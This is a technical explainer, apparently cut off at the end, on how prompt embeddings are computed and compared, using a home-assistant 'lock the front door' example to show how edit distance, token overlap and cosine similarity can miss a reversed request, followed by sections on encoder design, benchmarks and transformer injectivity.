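# Query embeddings for similarity search and prediction, and how distance between vectors differs from distance between prompts

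## Prompts, vectors and the different ways of measuring nearness

A query embedding is a list of numbers that a model called an encoder computes from a prompt. The prompt, or query, is the text, or sometimes the image, that a user or program sends to a model. The list is a vector, which represents a point in the embedding space. A program that has stored the vectors of ten thousand earlier prompts can find the prompts most similar to a new one by looking for the vectors nearest to its own. This lets developers reuse saved answers and predict which language model should handle a request.

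Distance between prompts can also be measured directly, in characters, words or pixels, and it often doesn't match the distance between their vectors. Neither distance is enough to determine whether two prompts are requests for the same thing, which is usually what the system's builder wants to know.

Take an imaginary home assistant that receives the request "lock the front door". Four other messages reach it:

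- "lock the fornt door", the same request with a typing error
- "secure the main entrance", a paraphrase
- "unlock the front door", a reversal that changes one word
- "play the next song", which has nothing to do with doors

The typing error and the paraphrase are meaning-preserving edits, because the user still wants the door locked. The reversal is a meaning-changing edit.

### From text to tokens to a vector

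Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer program cuts it into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give two reasons for not using a list of words alone. First, some writing systems, such as Chinese, don't put spaces between words, and linguists disagree about where the boundaries fall. Second, the number of distinct words in a body of text grows a little faster than the square root of its length, so any fixed list of words will lack some.

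Byte-pair encoding, the standard way to build the list, starts from single characters. According to the University of Washington's *Tokenization* lecture, the algorithm counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a collection of documents, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats until the list reaches the size the developer wants. Common words end up as single tokens, while odd spellings are split, as in an example from the notes for Columbia University's natural language processing course, *COMS 4705*, where the long word "undoubtedly" is one token but "beeaaaach" is several.

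A typing error can therefore be a bigger change for an encoder than for a human reader. "Front" is almost certainly one token, but a tokenizer might split "fornt" into "f", "orn" and "t", replacing a familiar token with three uninformative ones. "Unlock" is an ordinary word and will probably stay whole.

The encoder, a trained neural network, takes the sequence of tokens and returns a vector of the same size whether the prompt has four words or four hundred. *SemanticALLI* (2026) describes a cache for business-data requests that uses vectors of 3,072 numbers from an OpenAI model. The network's training determines which prompts get nearby vectors.

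### Distances between raw inputs

The raw input space is the set of possible inputs as users send them: character strings, token sequences or grids of pixels. Several distances exist on it, and for short texts anyone can calculate them by hand.

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. "Lock" becomes "unlock" with two insertions. Swapping two letters, as in "fornt" for "front", counts as two substitutions. Edits can also be counted in whole words, as in an example from Stanford University teaching slides that scores speech transcripts against a reference.

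Hamming distance counts the positions at which two strings of equal length differ. It is 2 for the typing error and undefined for the reversal, because that string is two characters longer.

Token overlap, also known as the Jaccard index, is the number of distinct tokens two texts share divided by the number of distinct tokens in the two combined. "Lock the front door" and "unlock the front door" share three of their five distinct words, so their overlap is 0.6.

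The table gives the values for all four messages, with whole words as the tokens.

| Compared with "lock the front door" | Character edits | Word edits | Token overlap | Same request? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "lock the fornt door" | 2 | 1 | 3/5 = 0.60 | yes |
| "unlock the front door" | 2 | 1 | 3/5 = 0.60 | no, the opposite |
| "secure the main entrance" | 16 | 3 | 1/7 = 0.14 | yes |
| "play the next song" | 11 | 3 | 1/7 = 0.14 | no |

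None of the three distances separates prompts that make the same request from prompts that make a different one. The typing error ties with the reversal on all three. The paraphrase ties with the song request when measured by words, and when measured by characters it is further from the original than the song request is. Splitting "fornt" into three pieces makes the result slightly worse, because the typing error's overlap with the original is then 3/7, or 0.43, which is lower than the reversal's.

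The example is contrived, but the pattern also appears elsewhere. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) compared instructions with their natural reversals and with faithful rewrites. The reversals had a token overlap of about 0.72 with the original, compared with about 0.06 for the full rewrites. The test set had only twenty starting sentences, but the pattern has a general explanation. People reverse an instruction by adding or swapping a word, and they restate it by replacing most of the words.

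For images, the raw distance compares pixels. One common measure is the largest change to any single pixel, and another is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose a grey image has 10,000 pixels on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Adding 2 to every pixel gives a distance of 2 under the first measure and 200 under the second. Changing one pixel by 200 gives a distance of 200 under both. A claim that a perturbation (a change to the input) is "small" is therefore incomplete unless it names the distance measure.

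These measures show why vectors are useful. A system that looks for an identical string will miss both the typing error and the paraphrase, and *SemanticALLI* treats exact matches as the exception in practice. A search that allowed some edits would find the song before the paraphrase. The benefit of searching by vector depends on the workload. *KGCache* (2026) tested the reuse of stored facts in question answering over knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts. With room for 500 entries and a similarity cutoff of 0.90, vector matching gained a modest 4 percentage points over exact matching on one benchmark, WebQSP. A service whose users keep asking the same few things in new words would presumably gain more.

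### Distances between vectors

The usual measure between two vectors a and b is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the dot product (multiply the vectors number by number and add the results) and ‖a‖ is the length of a. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Euclidean distance, ‖a − b‖, is the straight-line distance between the two points. The two measures can give different results because cosine similarity ignores length. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of 1 but lie 5 apart.

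Scaling every vector to length 1 removes the disagreement. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, gives the short proof for such unit vectors:

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2(a · b) = 1 + 1 − 2 cos(a, b) = 2 − 2 cos(a, b)

A toy encoder that returns two numbers might map "lock the front door" to (0.6, 0.8) and "unlock the front door" to (0.8, 0.6). Both vectors have length 1, and their cosine is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. They differ by 0.2 on each axis, so the squared distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, which equals 2 − 2 × 0.96. For vectors of length 1, the distance goes down whenever the cosine goes up, so both measures rank stored vectors in the same order.

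The angles between vectors are not necessarily meaningful. In 2024, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus showed that, in a family of recommender models, stretching the axes of one set of vectors and shrinking those of the other set to compensate changes the cosines but leaves every prediction the same. Bouhsine, responding to their paper, accepts this result but blames training that leaves the vectors' lengths free. On this view, developers should enforce unit length during training, because scaling the vectors afterwards keeps any distortion that training produced.

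Embedding distance correlates with some measures of distance between prompts and hardly at all with others. Singh and Agarwal (2026), in *Iterated Integrals as Lexical Fingerprints*, correlated embedding distances with several string measures on STS-12, a benchmark of sentence pairs. For MiniLM, a small encoder, the correlation was 0.025 with character edit distance and 0.608 with a distance based on word overlap. For an embedding model from the Qwen family, the correlations were 0.063 and 0.561. Wording clearly affects these vectors, through shared words far more than through the number of changed letters. However, the sentences in each pair were written separately, and in such pairs shared words and shared meaning tend to go together. The correlations are therefore little help in predicting how a single edit to a prompt changes its vector.

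### Nearest neighbours and threshold gates

A k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) search returns the k stored items closest to a query under a stated distance, which together are called the query's neighbourhood. The name kNN also covers methods that use these items to make a decision, for instance by majority vote. The search always returns something, however distant, so a system needs an added rule to determine whether any item is close enough.

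The common rule is a threshold gate, which treats two texts as equivalent when their similarity passes a fixed number. Frias collected examples from working software. LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building applications on language models, includes a component that marks an answer correct when its cosine similarity to a reference answer reaches 0.8. A filter in LangChain, a similar toolkit, drops a document as redundant at 0.95. A guard in one production system checks whether a rewritten instruction still matches the original and raises an alarm only below 0.60.

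The next table applies those three cutoffs to the home assistant. The cosines are made up for illustration, and the distances are calculated from them using the identity above.

| Compared with "lock the front door" | Cosine (illustrative) | Euclidean distance | Passes 0.60 | Passes 0.80 | Passes 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "unlock the front door" | 0.96 | 0.28 | yes | yes | yes |
| "secure the main entrance" | 0.85 | 0.55 | yes | yes | no |
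| "lock the fornt door" | 0.78 | 0.66 | yes | no | no |
| "play the next song" | 0.10 | 1.34 | no | no | no |

If the assistant had stored all four messages, the nearest neighbour of "lock the front door" would be the command to unlock it. Raising the similarity threshold to 0.95 would not help, because only the unlock command, which should be rejected, would pass. A real encoder may not order the messages this way, but a similarity of 0.96 for a reversed instruction is realistic, because Frias measured that value for a clinical instruction in which "administer" replaced "withhold".

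If prompt A asks for the same thing as B, and B asks for the same thing as C, then A and C also ask for the same thing. Closeness between vectors may not carry over in this way, whatever the vectors represent. Suppose the toy encoder also produces a third vector, (0.936, 0.352). The cosine of (0.8, 0.6) with both this vector and (0.6, 0.8) is 0.96, but the cosine between those two is only 0.84. Both of the closer pairs would pass a gate at 0.95, and the third pair would fail. A system that compares each rewrite only with the previous one can therefore drift far from the original prompt without any single comparison failing.

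### Similar text, similar vector, same request

Two prompts can have similar text, have similar vectors or make the same request, and these are separate comparisons. Text similarity can be measured by counting, once someone has picked a distance. Vector similarity depends on the encoder as well as the distance, so it can change when a developer swaps one encoder for another. Whether the requests are the same depends on what the sender wants, and a practical test is whether one answer or action would serve both prompts.

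*Semantic Distance Measurement based on Multi-Kernel Gaussian Processes* (2025) separates the first two questions in its review of earlier methods. Measures computed on raw text work well where shared words go with shared meaning, but they fail on negation. Embedding measures usually assume a smooth geometry that fits some kinds of meaning badly, such as fine gradations of sentiment. *SAGE* (2025), a benchmark for similarity measures, addresses the third question by specifying how a good measure should rank altered versions of a document. A version with typing errors or swapped synonyms should score closest to the original, followed by a summary, and then by a version with a negation or an altered fact. The illustrative cosines for the home assistant break that order, since the reversal scores above the typing error.

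Measurements on real encoders show that edit distance and vector distance can rank the same changes differently. *Prototype Transformer* (2026) includes a set of 3,500 sentence pairs, 500 for each of seven kinds of harmless edit, with the average number of character edits and the average cosine under MiniLM. Typing errors changed about one character and lowered the cosine to 0.775, while abbreviations such as "Dr." for "Doctor" changed about seven characters and lowered it only to 0.894. Adding or removing punctuation took about as many edits as a typing error but barely changed the vector. The set includes only pairs with a cosine above 0.75, which probably excludes the typing errors that lowered the cosine most, so their true average may well be lower.

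Individual examples show that an edit can change a prompt's meaning and still leave the vectors close together. *SemanticALLI* reports a cosine of about 0.96 between "Show DDA Revenue by channel" and "Show GA4 Revenue by channel". The prompts differ by three character edits, but DDA and GA4 stand for incompatible ways of crediting revenue to advertising channels, so the answer to one is wrong for the other. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) starts from two long sentences about grant funding that differ only in "may" and "may very well". The SONAR encoder gives them a cosine of 0.96. Negating one of the sentences raises it to 0.98.

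| Case | Example | Change in the text | Cosine | Same request or meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small text change, large vector change | Typing errors (*Prototype Transformer*) | 1.03 character edits on average | 0.775 | yes |
| Large text change, small vector change | Abbreviations (*Prototype Transformer*) | 7.23 character edits on average | 0.894 | yes |
| Small in both, meaning kept | Punctuation (*Prototype Transformer*) | 1.09 character edits on average | 0.983 | yes |
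| Small in both, meaning changed | "DDA" for "GA4" (*SemanticALLI*) | 3 character edits | about 0.96 | no |
| Small in both, meaning changed | Negated funding sentence (*Text Corpora as Concept Fields*) | one negation in a long sentence | 0.98 | no |

"Large" and "small" are relative here. A cosine of 0.775 is still much higher than that of two unrelated sentences. The rows come from three different encoders, so a gap of a few hundredths between them means little. Even so, moving a comma and negating a sentence both produced a cosine of about 0.98, so a reader could not tell from the cosine alone which change had been made.

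## Choosing how to turn a prompt into a vector

Moving a comma in a prompt and adding a negation can both produce a vector whose cosine similarity to the original prompt's vector is about 0.98. This happens because of choices developers make when building and running an encoder, including how it combines its tokens, which examples it learned from and how many numbers the vector keeps.

### The computation, step by step

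Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *EmbeddingGemma 2*, describe a Google encoder small enough to run on a phone. It processes a text prompt in six steps:

1. The tokenizer cuts the prompt into L tokens.
2. A lookup table supplies a starting vector of 512 numbers for each token.
3. The vectors pass through 24 layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from the other tokens into each token's vector, so "front" ends up with different numbers in "front door" and "weather front". The output is one hidden state per token.
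4. Pooling averages the L hidden states into a single vector of 512 numbers.
5. Projection multiplies that vector by a matrix, which gives 768 numbers.
6. Normalisation divides the result by its length, so that every vector has length 1.

If h₁ to h_L are the final hidden states and W is the projection matrix, the last three steps are:

p = (h₁ + … + h_L) / L

embedding = Wp / ‖Wp‖

Tokenising keeps nearly all of the text, although some tokenisers convert capitals to lowercase, and encoders usually cut off text beyond their maximum length. Pooling compresses far more, turning 51,200 numbers into 512 for a prompt of 100 tokens. The projection to 768 numbers can't restore the lost information, because the output still varies in at most 512 independent directions. Normalisation discards only the vector's length.

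### Pooling

Mean pooling gives every token the same weight, so changing a single word changes the average less in a longer prompt. Suppose all the hidden states of a prompt are the same vector, and an edit replaces one with a perpendicular vector of equal length. With four tokens, the cosine between the old and new averages is 3/√10, or 0.95. With 100 tokens, it is 0.99995. Real encoders can respond more strongly, because attention lets one changed token alter the hidden states of the others. Even so, the arithmetic helps explain why adding "not" to a long prompt may barely move its vector.

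An encoder can instead use the hidden state of one token. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, places a special marker before the text, and developers often use the marker's hidden state as the vector for the whole sentence. Generative language models read in one direction, so each hidden state reflects only its own token and earlier ones, and only the last token's state can reflect the whole prompt. Developers usually append a fixed end marker and use its state, so that the vector doesn't come from the state of whatever punctuation the user typed last.

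*Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) compared pooling methods by measuring how closely the cosine similarities of sentence pairs matched human similarity ratings in rank order. The scores are rank correlations multiplied by 100. Max pooling keeps the largest value across the token vectors at each position.

| Encoder | Mean | First token | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without further training (average of seven test sets) | 54.8 | 29.2 | not tested |
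| BERT after training on logical relations between sentences | 80.8 | 79.8 | 79.1 |
| BERT after training on similarity ratings | 87.4 | 86.6 | 69.9 |

The top row comes from different test data, so only comparisons within a row are exact. Mean and first-token pooling perform very differently in the untrained model, but almost the same once the network has been trained with the pooling method. A developer using an already trained encoder should therefore keep the pooling method it was trained with.

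### Contrastive training

Most encoders learn which prompts belong together through contrastive training. Each training example contains a query and a positive, a text that should lie near it. Negatives are texts that should lie further away. Many of them don't need to be collected separately, because the positives of other queries in the same batch can serve as negatives. Developers also add hard negatives, which resemble a correct answer but aren't correct.

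The loss for one query is:

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the query and its positive, and the sum runs over the similarities s⁻ to all the negatives. The fraction in brackets is the probability that the model assigns to the positive. The temperature τ is a small number that controls how much a difference in similarity affects this probability.

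Take a temperature of 0.05, a positive at similarity 0.9 and negatives at 0.7 and 0.1. Dividing by the temperature gives 18, 14 and 2, so the probability is:

1 / (1 + e⁻⁴ + e⁻¹⁶) ≈ 0.98

The loss is only 0.018, so training changes the encoder little. If the only negative is a hard one at 0.88, the probability falls to 1 / (1 + e⁻⁰·⁴), or about 0.60, and the loss rises to 0.51. The slope of the loss with respect to a negative's similarity is that negative's share of the probability divided by the temperature. It is about 8 for the hard negative and 0.36 for the one at 0.7. The negative at 0.1 has almost no effect, so an encoder learns fine distinctions mainly from negatives that are already close.

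By choosing which pairs count as "the same", developers therefore determine which differences the vectors lose. Suppose a training set pairs questions with pages that answer them, and one page of a manual explains both how to lock the front door and how to unlock it. The loss pulls both questions towards that page. Schechter Vera and colleagues also leave out negative comparisons between examples that share a target, since these would usually push related texts apart. Here, that removes the comparison that would have separated the two questions. The resulting encoder would be good at finding the page but would struggle to tell the questions apart. One remedy is to add reversed instructions as hard negatives, and some researchers have retrained encoders this way.

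What counts as "the same" can differ a lot between training sets. In one experiment, Reimers and Gurevych treated sentences from the same section of a Wikipedia article as positives and sentences from its other sections as negatives. For a sentence saying that the broadcaster Alice Arnold joined a BBC drama company in 1988, the positive was about media attention in 2012 and the negative was about Arnold's golf. An encoder trained on about 1.8 million such triplets placed the positive closer than the negative in 80% of the test cases. It was good at grouping sentences by theme, but it would be useless for checking whether two sentences state the same fact.

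Developers can also train a small encoder to copy a larger one's vectors, which is called distillation. EmbeddingGemma 2 was trained mostly this way, from Google's larger Gemini Embedding 2, before a final contrastive stage. In an intermediate version, the contrastive stage raised the average score on image, video and document tasks from 52.3 to 55.5, while a similar amount of extra distillation added almost nothing. Distillation presumably also passes on the larger model's weaknesses.

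### From word counts to neural encoders

The idea of comparing texts as vectors is older than neural encoders. In the vector space model, which Gerard Salton and colleagues described in 1975, each word in the vocabulary has its own position in the vector. The usual weighting, TF-IDF, multiplies the number of times a word occurs in a text by log(N/n), where N is the number of texts in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. Each occurrence of a word therefore counts more when fewer texts contain it.

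The home assistant's five messages can serve as a tiny collection. "The" occurs in all five, so its weight is log(5/5), which is 0. "Lock" and "front" each occur in two messages and "door" in three. The cosines with "lock the front door" are then:

- "lock the fornt door": 0.41
- "unlock the front door": 0.41
- "secure the main entrance": 0
- "play the next song": 0

TF-IDF fails on these messages in the same way as token overlap, but it is still useful when exact names or codes matter. It gives rare words such as part numbers a high weight, and it has no training that could lead it to treat two different part numbers as similar.

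Word2vec, which Google researchers published in 2013, learns one vector per word from the words that usually surround it. The vectors for "secure" and "lock" can lie close together, but so can those for "lock" and "unlock", because they appear in similar contexts. Averaging the word vectors gives a sentence vector but discards word order, so "copy the file from A to B" and "copy the file from B to A" get identical vectors.

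BERT takes word order and context into account, but its sentence vectors were at first poor for measuring similarity. In the seven tests of similarity, Reimers and Gurevych found that averaged BERT states scored 54.8, while averaged vectors from GloVe, a 2014 method similar to word2vec, scored 61.3. Yet a classifier trained on the BERT vectors averaged 84.9% accuracy on seven other tasks, compared with 81.5% for GloVe, so the BERT vectors did contain useful information. Reimers and Gurevych explain the difference by noting that a classifier can learn which positions in the vector matter, whereas cosine similarity treats them all equally.

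BERT did much better as a cross-encoder, which reads both sentences together, but this is slow. Finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences takes 49,995,000 passes through the network, one for each pair, or about 65 hours on the graphics processor used in the paper's tests. Sentence-BERT does the same search in about five seconds by encoding each sentence once and then comparing the vectors. Its smaller version, trained on sentence pairs with labels such as "entailment" and "contradiction", raised the similarity score to 74.9. Because Sentence-BERT encodes each prompt separately, it has to summarise the prompt without knowing what it will be compared with.

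Many current encoders start from generative language models. EmbeddingGemma 2, for example, began as a version of Gemma 4. Its developers let attention run in both directions, added the pooling and projection steps, and trained it on about 2.9 trillion tokens. A developer can also skip this retraining and take hidden states directly from a generative model, as some routers do. The model uses these states to predict the next token, so they may reflect how it is about to answer as well as what the prompt is about. But nothing in that training makes their cosines track similarity of meaning, and BERT's early results are a reason not to assume that they do.

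An image encoder cuts a picture into small squares of pixels and turns them into vectors. Earlier systems such as CLIP have separate networks for pictures and text, so they can't process a prompt that mixes the two as a single input. EmbeddingGemma 2 places up to 280 image vectors by default among the text tokens, and its shared layers process the whole sequence. This limit determines how much detail is kept. In Schechter Vera and colleagues' tests of an intermediate version of the model, the score for finding document pages was 51.6 with 70 vectors per image and 67.6 with 560. Other image encoders learn from people's judgements of which pictures look alike, so closeness between their vectors is meant to reflect how similar the pictures look to people.

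### Instructions and prefixes

Many encoders expect a short label before the text. For a search, EmbeddingGemma 2 takes "task: search result" and the word "query" before the user's question, while documents get labels for their title and text. For sentence similarity, clustering and classification, both texts in a comparison get the same label. The encoder runs the label through its layers with the prompt and includes the label's tokens in the average, so the same prompt has a different vector for each task.

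Search needs different labels for questions and documents because a question and its answer are often worded very differently. The vector for "How do I lock the front door?" should lie near the vector for the relevant manual page, even if another question is closer in wording. A system that looks for similar earlier prompts instead compares queries with queries, so the label for sentence similarity is the natural starting point, and the developer should apply it to both the stored prompts and each new one.

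Mixing labels can worsen results without causing an error, since the vectors have the same size either way. Training may also place queries and documents in separate regions of the space. To discourage this, Schechter Vera and colleagues treat other queries as negatives for a query and other documents as negatives for a document.

### Vectors that can be shortened

At four bytes per number, a million vectors take up about 3.1 gigabytes if each has 768 numbers and about 0.5 gigabytes if each has 128. Cutting numbers off the end of an ordinary vector is risky, because any position may hold important information. Matryoshka training applies the loss to the first 128 numbers, the first 256 and so on, as well as to the full vector, so the most useful information collects near the front. After cutting a vector, the developer must normalise it again.

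Dropping numbers from a vector can erase the difference between two prompts. In a toy example, the vectors (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) and (0.6, 0.64, −0.48) both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.54. Without the third number, they are identical. If that number was the one that distinguished "lock" from "unlock", no similarity threshold could separate the two prompts.

The cost of shortening EmbeddingGemma 2's vectors depends heavily on the task:

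| Numbers kept | English sentence similarity | English retrieval | Code tasks, average | Finding SQL for a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 83.2 | 51.7 | 78.7 | 72.5 |
| 512 | 83.3 | 51.6 | 77.2 | 61.1 |
| 256 | 83.1 | 49.4 | 76.2 | 60.9 |
| 128 | 82.5 | 43.7 | 71.4 | 59.7 |

Cutting vectors to 128 numbers lowers retrieval scores by eight points, a loss that a developer who checked only sentence similarity would miss. Scores for matching questions to SQL queries fall by eleven points at the first reduction in vector size, but averaging over code tasks mostly hides this drop.

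### The leading models of late 2026

Several companies released strong encoders in 2026, many of which handle more than text. Google's Gemini Embedding 2 places text, images, audio and video in one space. Loher, Twu and colleagues (2026) report in *Gemini Embedding 2* that it scored 69.9 on the multilingual version of MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, and 84.0 on the code version. Future AGI's *Best Embedding Models in 2026 on the Live MTEB Leaderboard* put Microsoft's harrier-oss-v1-27b first in the multilingual ranking among models with public weights in mid-October, with 74.3. Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding-8B was among the leaders in English, with 75.2.

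*Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* (Oldridge, 2026) reports that Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron family led the RTEB retrieval benchmark on 30 November. It also reports that the family had the best result on ViDoRe v3, a test of finding pages that contain charts, tables or scans, among models that store one vector per item. Two weeks earlier, *Simplify AI retrieval with embedding generation using Microsoft-Embedding-1* (Modi, 2026) had announced the top published ViDoRe v3 score for a Microsoft model. Both claims can be true because Oldridge's ViDoRe comparison covers only single-vector models. Cohere's *Embed 5* is another commercial option, aimed at companies with multilingual and financial documents.

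Small encoders have also become good. Jina AI's *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small* (2026) has 677 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and scores 71.7 on the English version of MTEB. EmbeddingGemma 2 scores 68.5 on the English version and 61.4 on the multilingual one. It uses 271 million parameters for text, and a compressed copy needs 191 megabytes of memory on a phone.

### What the benchmarks test and omit

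MTEB became the standard benchmark because it fixes the datasets, task types and measures, so models' scores can be compared (*Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, 2026). Its larger successor, *MMTEB*, has more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages. The tasks include retrieval, clustering, classification and rating sentence similarity.

All the MTEB datasets are public, so developers can adjust a model until its score rises, even if they never train on the test data. *Evaluating static models on RTEB* makes this criticism and presents RTEB as a partial answer because some of its data is private. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces RTEB, a New Benchmark for Evaluating Retrieval Models* (2025) reported the launch of a test version in October 2025. RTEB covers only retrieval, in fields such as law, finance and healthcare. By July 2026, MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* page had temporarily removed the column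 of private results, so a high rank may reflect only the public datasets.

The scoring methods, described in *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026), matter just as much for someone building a threshold gate. Similarity tasks use rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the cosines, not their values. For pairs that either match or don't, the benchmark tries many thresholds on the test set and keeps the best one. A developer has to fix the threshold before the real prompts arrive, so they should expect lower accuracy.

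Averages also hide weak spots. EmbeddingGemma 2 scores 96.5 on a task about duplicate questions but 56.4 on PAWS-X, whose sentence pairs share most of their words but often differ in meaning. A system needs a similar ability to separate "lock" from "unlock", but PAWS-X is only one of more than a hundred tasks in the average.

Encoders are also unreliable at representing quantities. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested whether 24 encoders gave closer vectors to closer quantities, using phrases such as "5 meters". On average the encoders ordered 68% of comparisons correctly, against 50% for guessing, and the best reached 75%. In both of the models the paper examined most closely, the vector for 2.5 metres was more similar to the one for 7.5 metres than to the one for 3 metres, apparently because 2.5 and 7.5 both contain a decimal point. Models with higher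 general benchmark scores weren't clearly better. Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 68.8%, slightly below the much older and smaller MiniLM at 69.7%. A high leaderboard rank is therefore poor evidence that an encoder will separate "wait 5 minutes" from "wait 50 minutes".

Some tasks may suit a generative language model better than an encoder. El Assadi and colleagues compared 26 encoders with ten generative models on 37 tasks. The best of each scored almost the same overall, with 77.2 for the encoder Octen-8B and 77.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but a run cost $0.11 with Octen-8B and $154 with Gemini. Gemini scored 8.5 points higher on retrieval, although the collections held at most 415 documents, few enough to fit in one prompt. For larger collections, combining the two is more practical. On BRIGHT, a benchmark where finding the right document takes reasoning, having a language model reorder an encoder's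 top 100 results raised the score from 22.3 to 35.1, at a cost of about $30.

### What to record

A stored vector is useful only with a record of the settings that produced it. The next table lists the settings to record, using EmbeddingGemma 2 as an example.

| Setting | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model, version and weight precision | EmbeddingGemma 2, 16-bit | A new version can have an unrelated space. Compressing the weights to 4 bits lowers the code score from 78.7 to 76.9. |
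| Input limits | 8,192 tokens in training, 280 vectors per image | Text or detail beyond the limit never reaches the vector. |
| Label before the text | "task: sentence similarity" | The same prompt has a different vector under each label. |
| Layer and pooling | Layer 24, mean | Other layers and pooling methods give other vectors. |
| Numbers kept | 768 | Distances at 128 numbers aren't the same as at 768. |
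| Normalisation and distance | Length 1, cosine | Without unit length, cosine and Euclidean distance can disagree. |
| Threshold and test data | Chosen by the builder | A cutoff is valid only for the settings above. |

The threshold needs retesting with every new encoder, because the typical cosine between unrelated texts varies from one encoder to another. Some encoders place all their vectors in a narrow cone, so even unrelated prompts score high. To counter this, Schechter Vera and colleagues add a term to the loss that pushes random pairs towards a cosine of 0. A threshold of 0.80 would be stricter for an encoder trained that way than for one with a narrow cone.

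Vectors from two encoders can't be mixed, even if both encoders are excellent, because the directions of the axes are arbitrary. The earlier toy encoder mapped "lock the front door" to (0.6, 0.8) and "unlock the front door" to (0.8, 0.6), with a cosine of 0.96. Suppose a second encoder gives the same vectors turned by 90 degrees, (−0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). Their cosine is still 0.96, so the second encoder works as well on its own. But the first encoder's vector for "lock the front door" has a cosine of 0 with the second encoder's vector for the same command and 0.28 with its vector for the unlock command, so a search that mixed the two encoders would rank the wrong command higher.

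A database won't necessarily detect this mistake. EmbeddingGemma 2 and its predecessor both produce 768 numbers, so their vectors would fit in the same table without an error. The safe solution is to keep the original prompts and re-encode them all whenever the model changes. Some developers avoid that work by making new models compatible with old vectors. Nemotron 3.5 adds images but keeps the previous version's text vectors, so customers can keep using their text indexes. Researchers have also found ways to translate vectors from one encoder's space to another's, in some cases without any paired examples. Translated vectors are approximations, so a builder who relies on them should test the threshold again on real prompts.

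## Checking what the vector preserves: information and distances

An encoder can preserve prompts in two separate ways. It can be injective, meaning that no two different prompts get exactly the same vector, and it can give prompts that are close together vectors that are also close together.

Preserving information and preserving distances are separate properties, and neither implies the other. A program that assigned every prompt its own random vector would distinguish all prompts but wouldn't place similar ones near each other. An encoder that ignores capitalization gives "Lock the door" and "lock the door" the same vector, so it isn't injective, but that rarely hurts a search for similar requests.

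### Why different prompts get different hidden states

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, in one large class of models, two different prompts almost never end up with the same hidden state. This is true even though many operations inside a language model discard information. For example, scaling vectors to length 1 turns (3, 4) and (6, 8) into the same vector.

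The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the design behind most generative language models, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Let r(s; θ) be the final-layer hidden state of the last token of prompt s, in a model with parameters θ. Suppose a developer draws the starting parameters at random from a continuous distribution, then trains the model for any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. With probability one, the following holds for all prompts up to the model's maximum length:

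s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

The proof begins with one pair of prompts and the squared distance between their states:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide where h is zero. Every component of the model is real-analytic, meaning that a power series gives its exact value near any point, so h is analytic too. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, such as isolated points on a line or a curve in a plane.

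Suppose a toy model has one parameter, and the states of two prompts are θ and θ². They are equal only at θ = 0 and θ = 1, and a random draw from a continuous range has probability zero of equaling either value. This depends on smoothness, because if the states were 0 and max(0, θ), they would be equal for every negative θ.

One setting of the parameters that separates the two prompts is enough to show that h isn't zero everywhere. If the last tokens differ, Nikolaou and colleagues choose parameters that reduce each prompt's last state to its last token's starting vector plus its position vector. If the prompts first differ earlier, they make the last position attend almost entirely to the place where they differ. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the union of the collision sets for all pairs also has measure zero.

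The probability of a collision stays at zero during training. A gradient step could raise it by moving a whole region of parameters onto a collision set, as a step that sent every θ to 1 would in the toy model. Gradient steps don't do this because each is an analytic map that, outside a measure-zero set, can stretch or bend small regions but not flatten them.

Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, proves a version of this result for every layer and for common training methods such as Adam, though not for training that clips or rounds the parameters. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension from hidden states to the model's next-token probabilities.

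### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in real models. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large text collections and Python code, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion in all. They counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none. The smallest distances were:

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
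|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Von Strauss found that vectors in Llama and Qwen models get longer from layer to layer. When divided by the average vector length, the smallest distances stayed roughly level, so their growth with depth doesn't mean that later layers separate prompts better.

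Randomly sampled prompts are an easy test because they are mostly about unrelated things. For a harder test, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts whose states were closest together and extended each with every token in the vocabulary, one at a time. With Gemma 3 1B, this produced more than 343 billion pairs of prompts that differ only in their last token, and again there were no collisions.

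### Where prompts can still merge

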